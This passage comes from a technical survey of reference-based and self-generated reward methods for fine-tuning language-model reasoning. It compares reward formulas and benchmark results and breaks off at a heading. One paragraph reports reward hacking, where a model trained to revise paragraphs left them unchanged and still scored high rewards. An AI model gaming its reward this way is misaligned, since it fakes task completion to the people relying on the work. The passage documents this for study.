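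*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) examines data with natural variety, including survey answers and computer programs. It measures variety by the chance that two independent draws agree, $\sum_a p(a)^2$, and compares the model's value with the target distribution's. Plain SFT moved all four models towards the target's variety, making some more varied and others less. The paper also proves that the gap between the two values must vanish as the model's expected loss on new data approaches its minimum. Likelihood training has the same guarantee for whole distributions, but the guarantee does not cover a model that overfits a few thousand single solutions.

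In board games, a position can have several equally good moves. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) found that SFT improved play but often reduced the variety of moves more than was needed for the gain in accuracy, especially when the model reasoned before moving. Training on several optimal moves for each position, without changing the loss, preserved more variety at similar strength.

When there is only one demonstration, a loss can artificially preserve variety, but it must do so selectively. Most tokens in a worked solution have only one sensible continuation, and spreading probability there adds errors. *SED-SFT* therefore encourages variety only at positions where the solution could branch. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tried a uniform entropy bonus during SFT. This made the model's token predictions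 less certain but did not improve pass@32. Training on fixed demonstrations does not test whether the alternatives the model keeps open lead to correct solutions.

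## Training experiments: rewarding generated solutions against a reference

To find out where a model's own lines of reasoning lead, training has to let the model write them. The methods below do this and then compare the result with a known answer or text. Most of them compute how probable the reference answer becomes after the generated reasoning, so nothing has to judge whether an answer the model wrote is correct. (Rewards that use no reference at all come in the next section.)

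### The objective

Let $h$ be the reasoning that a model samples for a problem $x$, and $a^*$ the reference answer. The model's total probability of giving that answer is an average over all the reasoning it might write, $p(a^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,p(a^* \mid x, h)$. The logarithm of this average is hard to estimate from a few samples. Taking the logarithm first gives a simpler objective:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(a^* \mid x, h)\big] \;\le\; \log p_\theta(a^* \mid x).$$

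The inequality holds because the logarithm is concave, so $J$ is a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the answer. The parameters affect both the reasoning and the answer's probability after it, and the gradient therefore has two terms:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{h}\big[\log p_\theta(a^* \mid x, h)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(h \mid x) + \nabla \log p_\theta(a^* \mid x, h)\big].$$

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) describes the term on the right as the analogue of SFT. It raises the likelihood of the reference answer, with the model's own reasoning as part of the prompt. The term on the left is reinforcement learning, with the reference answer's log-probability as the reward. As in GRPO, reasoning becomes more probable only if its reward is above the average for the same problem.

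In the four-sequence example, let the first token be the reasoning and the second the answer, and let the reference answer be b. After a, the answer b has probability 1 and the reward is 0. After b, it has probability 0.5 and the reward is −0.69. The average reward is −0.42, so a earns an above-average reward and the left-hand term makes it more probable as the first token. SFT on the demonstration bb would instead make b more probable as the first token, although b leads to the reference answer only half the time.

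This training reduces exposure bias in the reasoning but not in the answer. The model now learns from reasoning it wrote itself, but the reward still scores each answer token given the reference's earlier tokens.

### Turning token probabilities into one reward

A reference answer of $n$ tokens gives $n$ probabilities, $p_1$ to $p_n$, and the methods differ in how they combine them. The table applies four formulas to an invented ten-token answer.

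| Reward | Formula | All tokens at 0.9 | One at 0.01, nine at 0.9 | All tokens at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | $\prod_i p_i$ | 0.35 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Length-normalised product | $(\prod_i p_i)^{1/n}$ | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Mean probability | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i$ | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Log-probability | $\sum_i \log p_i$ | −1.05 | −5.55 | −6.93 |

Suppose the reasoning is right, but the model then prefers a synonym for one word of the reference, so it gives that word's token a probability of only 0.01. The product of the token probabilities falls by a factor of 90, almost to its level when the reasoning leaves every token at a probability of 0.5, while their mean falls only from 0.90 to 0.81.

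The same ten probabilities could also come from reasoning that leads to a wrong number in an otherwise predictable sentence. A formula that uses only these probabilities can't distinguish the two cases, so reducing the penalty for synonyms also reduces the penalty for wrong numbers.

For a given reference answer, the product of the token probabilities, its length-normalised version and the log-probability all rank pieces of reasoning in the same order, because each rises whenever the others do. They differ only in the size of the gaps between scores, whereas the mean of the token probabilities can change the order.

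VeriFree (2025) uses the product of the reference answer's token probabilities. This equals the chance that an answer sampled after the reasoning would match the reference exactly, so on average it gives the same reward as an exact-match check, but with less noise. If the chance is 0.3, the check returns 1 or 0 at random, while the product is always 0.3. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that the variance is never larger than with sampling, provided that only one answer string counts as correct. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes the drawback as false negatives, since the product gives little credit to correct answers worded differently from the reference.

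### RLPR and the mean probability

In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) rejected the product of the token probabilities because it is too sensitive to single tokens. In their example, the reference tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but raises the mean only from 0.54 to 0.55.

The reward is the mean probability minus the same score computed without any reasoning, clipped to between 0 and 1. The subtraction removes credit for answers the model could already guess from the question. The method also drops prompts for which all the sampled reasoning gets nearly the same reward.

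To test the reward, people labelled eight responses to each of 50 general and 50 mathematical prompts as right or wrong. On the general prompts, the mean probability had an AUROC of about 0.90, compared with 0.61 for a rule-based verifier and 0.69 for a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier model. On the mathematical prompts, the rule-based verifier already reached 0.95. The general-prompt result of 0.90 is far above the 59% that Taubenfeld and colleagues measured when they ranked answers by length-normalised probability, but the comparison mainly shows how much a reference answer helps.

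Yu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 prompts from outside mathematics. The last column averages seven benchmarks in science, general knowledge and mathematics.

| Training | TheoremQA | Minerva | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.4% | 37.6% | 6.5% | 40.9% |
| Rule-based verifier | 52.2% | 54.9% | 17.7% | 52.6% |
| Verifier model | 52.1% | 51.7% | 16.0% | 52.0% |
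| Product (VeriFree) | 47.6% | 49.0% | 12.5% | 49.4% |
| Mean probability (RLPR) | 55.4% | 56.5% | 16.3% | 53.6% |

The lead over the rule-based verifier averaged one point. It was larger for Llama-3.1-8B (42.3% against 38.5%) and smaller for Gemma2-2B (26.0% against 25.3%). Outside mathematics, rule-based matching misses many correct free-form answers, so a softer reward has an advantage on this training set.

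When RLPR's reward was changed from the mean of the token probabilities to their product, the sequence likelihood, accuracy on TheoremQA fell from 55.4% to 33.5%, below the untrained model's accuracy. VeriFree avoids this drop by keeping only prompts whose reference answers have at most seven tokens. The product is thus usable for short answers but works poorly for long ones.

Yu and colleagues graded many of the test answers with language models. *Checking the Checkers* points out that the same method gets different scores in papers that use different graders, so these figures can be compared with one another but not with those from other studies.

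### Probability or log-probability

Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared all these rewards under the same conditions, using 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models that already followed instructions. The table shows Qwen's results on MATH. Perplexity here measures how poorly the model predicts the reference answer, so lower is better.

| Training | Greedy accuracy | Accuracy at temperature 1 | Perplexity |
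|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of a sampled answer | 55.9% | 55.4% | 8.25 |
| Product | 56.5% | 53.3% | 5.85 |
| Mean probability | 57.4% | 47.3% | 1.97 |
| Log-probability | 56.8% | 44.2% | 1.55 |
| SFT on the answer, no reasoning | 18.3% | 12.0% | 1.99 |

With greedy decoding, the choice of reward makes little difference. Across both models and two mathematics datasets, training with the likelihood-based rewards gave scores between 0.4 points below and 3.9 points above those from the correctness reward. At temperature 1, however, the log-probability reward lowered the score on this dataset by 11 points.

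A small calculation, not from the paper, explains the pattern. In the earlier problem, the two candidate answers are correct with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The expected probability reward is highest if the model always gives the first answer, and the expected log-probability reward is highest if it gives the first answer 60% of the time. Greedy decoding is right 60% of the time in both cases. A random sample is right 60% of the time after training on probability, but only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time after training on log-probability. The log-probability reward keeps the model's uncertainty calibrated, which helps when drawing many samples but makes a single random sample less accurate.

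### When the reasoning disappears

The results differ when the reference is a long text. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also trained on about 50,000 theorems with written proofs, where no program can check the output. These are the figures for Qwen.

| Training | Perplexity of the reference proof | Tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.27 | 226 |
| Product | 3.27 | 225 |
| Mean probability | 2.78 | 10 |
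| Log-probability | 2.77 | 5 |
| SFT, no reasoning | 2.77 | 5 |

The model learned nothing when the reward was the product of the token probabilities. At the untrained model's average log-probability of −1.18 per token, a 300-token proof has a probability of about $10^{-154}$, and differences between numbers that small give no usable signal. The log-probability reward lowered perplexity, but the model's reasoning shrank to five tokens, the length of the formatting markers alone. With no reasoning left, the training had turned into SFT and reached the same perplexity.

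Before training, shorter reasoning was correlated with a higher log-probability of the reference, both in mathematics problems and in proofs. Reinforcement learning therefore shortened the reasoning at first. The length later recovered on problems with short answers, but not on proofs. Penalties that kept the reasoning long made the results worse. Teaching the model to reason before writing proofs, prior to reinforcement learning, stabilised the length, but the final perplexity only matched that of SFT.

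Kwiatkowski and colleagues have no complete explanation. They suggest that long reasoning may need much more training before it improves results, and mention an earlier study whose method outperformed SFT on long answers after about ten times as much training. Writing a long answer may also give the network enough computation to reason internally as it writes. The teacher forcing noted above may contribute too, since a model given the first half of a correct proof has less need to plan the second half.

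They call log-probability the only reward that works everywhere, but mean probability came within 0.01 of it on proofs. They measured only how well the models predicted the reference proofs, so we don't know whether any of the models wrote better proofs.

### Weighting the tokens that depend on the reasoning

Most tokens in a long answer are predictable whatever the reasoning was, so an average over all tokens obscures the few that depend on it. In *Native Reasoning Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) weight each token in proportion to $-\log p_i^{0}$, where $p_i^{0}$ is its probability without any reasoning. A token with $p_i^{0} = 0.05$ then counts 58 times as much as one with $p_i^{0} = 0.95$.

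They trained three base models on 200,000 varied question–answer pairs and tested them on nine benchmarks. The averages below are calculated from the nine separate scores, because the paper's overall figures for the two Llama models are about two points higher than the mean of those scores.

| Training | Llama 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 34.5% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| Log-probability | 32.0% | 37.6% | 46.5% |
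| Product | 33.2% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Mean probability | 33.6% | 43.7% | 48.8% |
| Length-normalised product | 35.4% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Weighted by $-\log p_i^{0}$ | 38.2% | 46.3% | 54.5% |

The length-normalised product beat both the plain product and the log-probability on all three models, although all three formulas rank reasoning identically. The size of the reward gaps and the weight each formula gives to the SFT-like term must therefore matter considerably. Under the mean probability, the Llama models' reasoning soon became short and repetitive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to easy tokens, which keep the mean high even when the reasoning is empty. Yu and colleagues saw no collapse with the same kind of reward, but they trained on a different set of questions and used additional safeguards. The log-probability, product and mean-probability rows are Wang and colleagues' own versions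 of earlier methods, so part of the gap may come from their settings.

Weighting tokens by difficulty alone also gives extra weight to words that are unlikely after any reasoning, such as an odd synonym. In *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) avoid this by sampling several pieces of reasoning and measuring how much each reference token's probability varies between them. Token $i$'s weight is proportional to $e^{\omega \sigma_i}$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of its probability and $\omega$ is between 1 and 2. A synonym that stays unlikely has a $\sigma_i$ near zero and gets no extra weight. The method also clips very high and very low probabilities, whose small fluctuations are mostly noise.

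The standard deviation of a probability can hardly exceed 0.5, so the weighting can make a token count at most about $e^{1} \approx 2.7$ times as much as one whose probability is constant. The gains are correspondingly modest. On FinQA, a set of numerical questions about company reports, the weighted reward reached 67.1% accuracy, compared with 66.8% for the plain mean and 66.4% for log-probability, while a reward based on correctness reached 69.0%. On the revision of scientific paragraphs, where hundreds of tokens dilute the signal, the trained model's answers beat the untrained model's in 57.8% of comparisons, compared with 54.3% for the mean and 49.5% for log-probability.

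Log-probability did worst of these likelihood rewards in Xu and colleagues' experiments and best in Kwiatkowski and colleagues' proof experiments. Xu and colleagues compared the answers that the models wrote, whereas Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured perplexity, which favours the log-probability reward because it is close to what that reward optimises.

Those written answers exposed another weakness, which is that the reward depends on the reasoning and the reference, not on the answer the model goes on to give. On the revision task, training sometimes produced a model that left the paragraph unchanged and still earned high rewards. Xu and colleagues address this by having a copy of the model from before training write yes-or-no criteria for each task and apply them to the sampled answers, which in effect makes that copy a judge. If too few answers pass, the program skips the whole group.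 With this check and a filter for uninformative prompts, the win rate rose to 63.7%.

### Paraphrases and long traces

Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, score the model's own answer $a$ and try to give paraphrases their due. The program samples $M$ pieces of reasoning $h_j$ and computes

$$R(a) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M} p(a \mid x, h_j)\; p(a^* \mid x, h_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} p(a \mid x, h_j)}.$$

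The reward is the average probability of the reference answer, with most weight on the reasoning that makes the model's answer $a$ likely. If the reference is "No" and the model writes "Quantum physics is not deterministic", the same reasoning supports both, so the reward is high. But a wrong answer can also earn some reward, because the formula measures whether the same reasoning makes both answers likely, not whether they mean the same thing. For a problem whose answer is 14, the response 14 earned 0.752, the wrong response 13 earned 0.313, and 94 earned almost nothing.

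Qwen3-8B trained on general questions with the new reward averaged 52.3% accuracy over six benchmarks, compared with 51.8% with a verifier model, 51.7% with rules and 48.4% with VeriFree. When the model was trained on mathematics, where rules reliably recognise equivalent answers, rules gave a higher average than the new reward (51.1% against 50.8%). On the 4-billion-parameter model, training with the new reward at $M = 16$ took 67 hours, compared with 58 hours with the verifier model.

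A more basic problem is that all such rewards may lose information as reasoning gets longer. In *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration*, Kao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sorted reasoning traces on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond by length. In long traces, the reference answer's probability was similar after correct and incorrect reasoning, and rewards for the same prompt varied less. GRPO learns only from reward differences within a group, so long traces give it little to learn from.

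Hard problems tend to produce long reasoning, which may explain some of this pattern. Kao and colleagues also offer a proof that the rewards converge, but the measurements are better evidence. The proof assumes that the part of the log-probability specific to each trace becomes equal across traces, and for traces of the same length, this is what it is meant to prove.

Their remedy samples fewer of the questions the model is most uncertain about, and penalises the longer traces in a group when all of them are long and their rewards are nearly equal. The penalty shortens reasoning but gives no signal about which long trace was correct. With Qwen3-4B, the remedy raised RLPR's average over seven benchmarks from 56.2% to 58.0% but lowered GPQA-Diamond from 43.4% to 40.7%. Partway through training, it had already overtaken RLPR on MMLU-Pro while generating 62% fewer tokens.

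### Matching features instead of tokens

A reference text can also serve without any probabilities. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, compare generated and reference texts through a feature network, a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning. The network reads a prompt together with a continuation, and its internal activations at a quarter, half and three quarters of its depth form a long vector $\phi$. Their method, Energy-Based Fine-Tuning (EBFT), tries to make the average vector of the model's continuations equal to that of real ones:

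$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FM}} = \mathbb{E}_x \Big\| \mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim p_\theta}[\phi(x, \hat y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[\phi(x, y)] \Big\|^2.$$

For each of many positions in a reference text, the model samples $n$ continuations of only eight tokens. Apart from a rescaling of the features, continuation $j$ gets the reward

$$r_j = \underbrace{2\,\phi_j \cdot \phi^*}_{\text{alignment}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{2}{n-1} \sum_{k \ne j} \phi_j \cdot \phi_k}_{\text{diversity}},$$

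where $\phi^*$ belongs to the reference. The alignment term favours continuations that resemble the reference, and the diversity term penalises those that resemble the other samples.

Suppose real texts continue in two ways equally often, with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and three of four samples continue in the first way. The alignment term averages 1 for both continuations. The diversity term subtracts 1.33 from each of the three similar samples and nothing from the fourth, so their rewards are −0.33 and 1. Training makes the rarer continuation more common until the two are balanced. Rewarding only similarity to the real texts would not correct the imbalance, because both continuations would receive the same average reward.

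The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FM}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the ordinary next-token loss and $\gamma$ is a small weight. Perfect probabilities minimise both terms, so they do not conflict in principle.

### How far generated text drifts

Jelassi and colleagues used the same features to measure drift. After supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-1.5B on programming questions with reference solutions, they found that the mismatch between generated and reference code grew with the length of the completion. They relate this to the finding by Braverman and colleagues (2019) that a model's uncertainty about its next token rises the longer it continues from its own text.

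An accompanying article, *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (2026), presents the growing mismatch as a failure of calibration. The paper is more careful, noting that with one reference per prompt, the measured quantity is $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FM}}$ plus the natural variance of the reference features. That variance also grows with length, so even a perfect model would show an upward curve.

Comparing the methods is more informative, because the variance is the same for every model tested on the same texts. EBFT had a lower mismatch than SFT at every length, even far beyond the eight tokens it trained on, so some of SFT's drift was avoidable. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B after training on the programming questions.

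| Training | Greedy accuracy | pass@16 | Cross-entropy on new reference code | Feature mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 | 0.361 |
| SFT | 48.3% | 72.8% | 0.289 | 0.315 |
| Reinforcement learning with unit tests | 53.5% | 75.2% | 0.774 | 0.442 |
| EBFT | 54.8% | 77.1% | 0.207 | 0.258 |

EBFT runs no unit tests but matched training that used them. After an epoch of SFT, though, training with unit tests scored higher on a single sample at temperature 0.6 (52.9%, against 51.0% for the best EBFT run). When trained on raw GitHub code, which has no tests, EBFT reached 54.8% with greedy decoding, compared with 50.4% for SFT. EBFT also scored slightly above SFT in translation with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

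The lower cross-entropy is surprising, because cross-entropy is what SFT minimises. Even with $\gamma = 0$, EBFT's cross-entropy was lower, at about 0.25. Jelassi and colleagues explain that matching the rescaled features approximates a whole-sequence likelihood loss when the model is already close to the data. That shows why the two objectives agree, but not why EBFT should reach a lower cross-entropy than SFT. The methods trained for the same number of epochs, but EBFT uses more computation per update because it generates text, so a comparison with SFT at equal compute would have been useful. On raw code the two cross-entropies were almost the same, 0.499 and 0.501.

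The gains held for Qwen models of up to 7 billion parameters. But none of the tasks involved long chains of reasoning, and eight tokens are too few for even one step of most arguments. Whether better-matched features lead to sounder worked solutions is untested.

### References and outside judges

All these methods replace the verifier with a reference, which someone still has to supply. Probability rewards need only a final answer, which is much less work to write than a full demonstration. EBFT can use any text. The quality of the reference matters. When Xu and colleagues replaced human revisions with ones from another language model, the win rate fell from 63.7% to 57.4%. A single reference also represents only one of the acceptable answers, and tasks such as creative writing may have no sensible reference.

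EBFT's feature network is neither a verifier nor a reward model, since it does not judge correctness and was not trained to score solutions. In control experiments by Jelassi and colleagues, a network with random weights worked only modestly worse, and a 7-billion-parameter network did no better than the 1.5-billion-parameter copy. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from comparing the model's own continuations with real text, not from what the network has learned. The network still determines which differences count, though, and a solution with one wrong sign may have almost the same features as a correct one.

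## Training experiments: learning from the model's own probabilities alone

Without a reference answer, a training method can use only the questions, the solutions the model writes and the probabilities the model gives them. Such training moves probability towards solutions the model already prefers, so it helps only if those solutions tend to be correct.

### How self-training can improve a model

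*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains why such training might help. Computing the probability of a finished solution is easy, but finding a model's most probable solution can be extremely hard. A model may therefore rank a good solution highly but rarely write it. Training can make the model write that solution more often, which the paper calls sharpening.

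They study two ways to do it. One draws $N$ solutions to each problem, keeps the one with the highest sequence score, and fine-tunes the model on the results. The other is reinforcement learning with the original model's sequence score as the reward and a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from that model. Its optimum is

$$\pi(y) \propto p(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{\log p(y)}{\beta}\right) = p(y)^{1 + 1/\beta},$$

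which is the power distribution with $\alpha = 1 + 1/\beta$. A penalty of one third gives $\alpha = 4$.

The amount of sampling depends on how much probability the original model gives its most probable solution $y^*$. Huang and colleagues measure this with the coverage coefficient

$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{p(y^* \mid x)}\right].$$

To learn the most probable solution on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of problems, the fine-tuning method needs roughly $C/\varepsilon$ samples per problem. In the worst case, any method that only samples and scores solutions needs more samples as $C$ grows. The four-sequence model has $C = 1/0.40 = 2.5$. A worked solution with a sequence score of −40 would need about $10^{17}$ samples, so the theorem, taken literally, is of little use for long texts. Huang and colleagues also prove versions that accept a solution close to the maximum, and these need much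 less coverage.

Sharpening can stop once $y^*$ has probability above one half. Each of its tokens then also has conditional probability above one half, so greedy decoding finds it. The reinforcement learning method also requires $y^*$ to be clearly more probable than the runner-up. Otherwise their rewards are almost equal and training barely separates them.

These guarantees concern probability, and the theory assumes that the most probable solutions are good. Huang and colleagues tested that assumption with seven models and six tasks. Choosing the most probable of 50 solutions beat a single ordinary sample in every combination of model and task, but it beat greedy decoding only in some. It failed when the model was weak at the task, as with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, or when the most probable solutions were too short to contain any reasoning.

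Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on the selected solutions. Compared with greedy decoding of the original model, accuracy rose by a relative 19% for Phi-3.5-Mini on MATH, 12% on a logic task and 2% on GSM8K, and by 9% for Mistral-7B on MATH. These figures are optimistic because the experiments covered only combinations of model and task where selection had already worked well, and the reported results come from the best checkpoint of each run.

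### Distilling the power distribution

*Sharpen Without Search* trains a model to write in one attempt what a power sampler finds with many. Ordinary distillation trains a student model to match a teacher's next-token probabilities. The paper's method, on-policy power distillation, instead trains the student to match the teacher's power distribution. The next-token probabilities of that distribution depend on every possible continuation, so the teacher cannot supply them directly, and the method runs the particle sampler during training to address this. In the main experiments, the teacher is a frozen copy of the student from before training, and $\alpha$ rises to 4 early in the run.

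1. The student writes 16 candidate solutions to a question at temperature $1/\alpha$, in blocks of 64 tokens.
2. After each block, the teacher computes the probability of the new tokens, which the sampler uses to reweight and resample the candidates.
3. Each finished solution $y_i$ gets a training weight $w_i$.
4. The student raises the likelihood of its own solutions in proportion to these weights.

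Apart from adjustments for resampling, the weights at $\alpha = 4$ are

$$w_i \propto \frac{p(y_i)^{2.8}\; p_\phi(y_i)^{0.3}}{q(y_i)},$$

where $p$ is the teacher, $p_\phi$ the student and $q$ the low-temperature distribution that produced the solution. The exponents come from the choice of divergence between student and target. If the student already matched the power distribution, $p_\phi$ would be proportional to $p^4$ and the numerator to $p^{2.8} \cdot p^{1.2} = p^4$, so further training would leave it unchanged. In the four-sequence example, a candidate ab starts with about six times the weight of a candidate ba.

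The full loss has a second term, the anchor:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{\bar T}\sum_{i} w_i \log p_\phi(y_i \mid x) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{\bar T N}\sum_{i,t} D\big(p_{1/\alpha}(\cdot \mid s_{i,t}) \,\|\, p_\phi(\cdot \mid s_{i,t})\big).$$

Here $\bar T$ is the average length of the $N$ solutions and $s_{i,t}$ is the text of solution $i$ before token $t$. The anchor keeps the student's next-token distributions close to the teacher's at temperature $1/\alpha$. It penalises the student for giving too little probability to tokens the teacher gives high probability, which protects against the student putting all its probability on one solution. It also pulls the student away from the main target. In the four-sequence example, the first term pulls the probability of ab toward 61%, while the anchor pulls it toward 16%.

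The best $\lambda$ depends on the model. Removing the anchor raised MATH500 accuracy by 9.25 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but lowered it by 4.75 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before any training, the Qwen model had gained 19.9 points from a lower temperature and the Llama model only 0.6, so testing a model at a lower temperature may indicate how much sharpening it can tolerate.

On 250 MATH500 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 66.8% with one solution per problem and 79.2% with the 16-candidate sampler. After training, it scored 78.4% with one solution, a gain of 11.6 points, or 94% of the sampler's 12.4-point gain. The remaining 0.8 points are two problems, so the exact share is uncertain. The trained model generates one ordinary solution per new question instead of 16 scored candidates. Training required generating 9,600 solutions, as many as the sampler's 15 extra candidates per question for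 640 questions, plus the computation for model updates.

Results at temperature 1 overstate the gains from training, because lowering the temperature alone improves many models. This table gives single-solution accuracy on 200 MATH500 problems.

| Model | Untrained, temperature 1 | Untrained, 0.25 | Trained, temperature 1 | Trained, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.3% | 70.1% | 73.3% | 78.5% |
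| Qwen3-14B-Base | 65.5% | 82.0% | 84.0% | 85.5% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 47.1% | 47.1% | 51.5% | 49.9% |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training added 23 points at temperature 1 but 8.4 at temperature 0.25. Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 65.5% to 78.3% at temperature 1, about what it would have scored at a lower temperature without training. Developers had already trained the DeepSeek model with a verifier, and lowering the temperature did not improve its score. A temperature effect therefore does not explain its gain of 4.4 points at temperature 1, though the 95% interval runs from 0.9 to 7.9.

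*Sharpen Without Search* also applies the method to a Qwen2.5-Math-7B checkpoint already trained with GRPO. MATH500 accuracy at temperature 1 rose from 64.0% to 73.3%, and GSM8K accuracy from 71.0% to 79.4%. The method alone had reached 73.3% and 86.5% from the original model, so doing GRPO first added nothing on MATH500 and left GSM8K lower. The paper concludes that the two kinds of training complement each other, but combining them gave the best result only on AIME, a 60-problem test, with 12.9% against 10.8% for either method alone.

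The trained student was still far from the power distribution. In a smaller Qwen model, training without the anchor about doubled the spread of the next-token log-probabilities, whereas fully sharpening each token at $\alpha = 4$ would quadruple it. The finished candidates' weights carried almost no information about correctness, since correct candidates' share of the total weight matched their share of the candidates to within half a percentage point. The sampler's benefit must therefore come from dropping weak attempts before they are complete, which is consistent with what Talwar and colleagues found.

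### Training on unfiltered samples

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Model Can Help Itself*, train a model on its own solutions without weighting or scoring them. In each round of their method, SePT, the model writes one solution per question, trains on all of them with the ordinary next-token loss, and writes the next batch with its updated parameters. Sampling starts at a temperature of 0.6 or 0.9, depending on the model, and rises to 1 over the first two of three passes through the questions. The training loss always uses temperature 1.

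The difference between the two temperatures provides the learning signal. If one token has a probability of 0.80 and the only alternative has 0.20, sampling at a temperature of 0.6 produces the first token 91% of the time. A model trained to fit these samples exactly would give that token a probability of 0.91, and a second round of sampling and training would raise it to 0.98. If every next-token distribution could change independently, these two rounds would match the original model sampled at temperatures of 0.6 and then 0.36, which requires no training. Any further benefit must come from the shared parameters, through which training on one text changes predictions in others.

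Li and colleagues therefore compared SePT with the untrained model at its best temperature. The average below covers pass@1, pass@8 and pass@32 on six mathematical benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained, best temperature | SePT | Change in pass@1 | Change in pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.7% | 55.0% | +16.8 | +6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.1% | 50.7% | +11.0 | +3.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 54.9% | 55.8% | +5.0 | −2.6 |
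| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.0% | 19.5% | +1.0 | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.9% | 37.8% | −0.4 | −1.9 |

Only the first two gains in the average are clearly larger than the noise. For the other seven of the nine models tested, the 95% interval includes zero. Li and colleagues also used this average to choose the SePT checkpoint and the untrained model's temperature, so the scores in both columns are somewhat inflated.

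One experiment tested whether SePT merely rescales the temperature by comparing the original and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B models on the same 240 partial texts. Changing the temperature never changes which token is most probable, but the two models had different most probable tokens in seven cases. This rules out pure temperature scaling, although so few differences don't show that they matter.

Stronger evidence comes from using the SePT-trained model's text to help the original model. At a sampling temperature of 0.3, a fresh copy of the original model scored 67.1% on MATH-500 after training on the SePT-trained model's solutions, and 50.2% after training on the original model's solutions. The original model also did better when it finished solutions begun by the SePT-trained model. On 107 questions, it solved 68.5% with those openings, 55.4% with its own openings of the same length, and 57.8%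 from scratch.

Part of SePT's improvement comes from giving an extractable answer more often. In a sample of training questions, a program could extract an answer from 95.1% of SePT's solutions and 81.1% of the original model's. Overall, 49.4% of SePT's solutions were correct, compared with 37.2% of the original model's. Among solutions with an extractable answer, 52% of SePT's and 46% of the original model's were correct. If the original model gave an extractable answer as often as SePT and its accuracy on those answers stayed the same, about half of the 12-point gap would close.

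The training text has to come from an improved model, but not necessarily from the newest version. When the original model trained on fresh samples from a frozen copy of itself, it reached 40.7% on MATH-500, compared with 65.0% for SePT. It reached 64.9% when the samples came from a frozen SePT-trained model. GRPO with a verifier averaged higher than SePT on the main question set for all three models compared.

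### Confidence as a reward

A more common approach uses GRPO but replaces the verifier's score with a measure of the model's confidence. Intuitor, the method in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025), uses self-certainty, which measures how far the next-token distributions are from uniform. The table gives MATH500 accuracy with greedy decoding after training on 7,500 MATH problems.

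| Model | Before | Intuitor | GRPO with reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.0% | 53.0% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.4% | 61.2% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.4% | 77.0% | 75.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.6% | 47.6% | 49.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 30.2% | 37.2% | 37.4% |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved mostly because it learned to answer coherently, not because it got better at mathematics. Before training, it answered chat prompts with repetitive nonsense and scored 0.2% on GSM8K. With Intuitor, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 61.8% after ten training steps and ended slightly lower, whereas with GRPO it was at 59.6% after ten steps and kept improving. Zhao and colleagues also emphasise Intuitor's better transfer to programming. On LiveCodeBench, Intuitor raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score from 9.3% to 15.3%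 while GRPO lowered it to 8.5%, but at 7 and 14 billion parameters the two methods were within a point of each other.

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) instead introduces RENT, which uses the negative entropy of the model's predictions as the reward, so more confident solutions score higher. It reports improvements for Qwen, Mistral and Llama models on mathematics and science benchmarks, with confidence near the final answer contributing most to the gains. Entropy can also serve directly as a training loss, without reinforcement learning. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) credits Agarwal and colleagues with the first study of entropy minimisation after pretraining. Li and colleagues compared a loss of this kind with SePT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model's average score rose from 43.7% to 51.3% with the entropy loss and to 55.0% with SePT.

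### Early gains and later collapse

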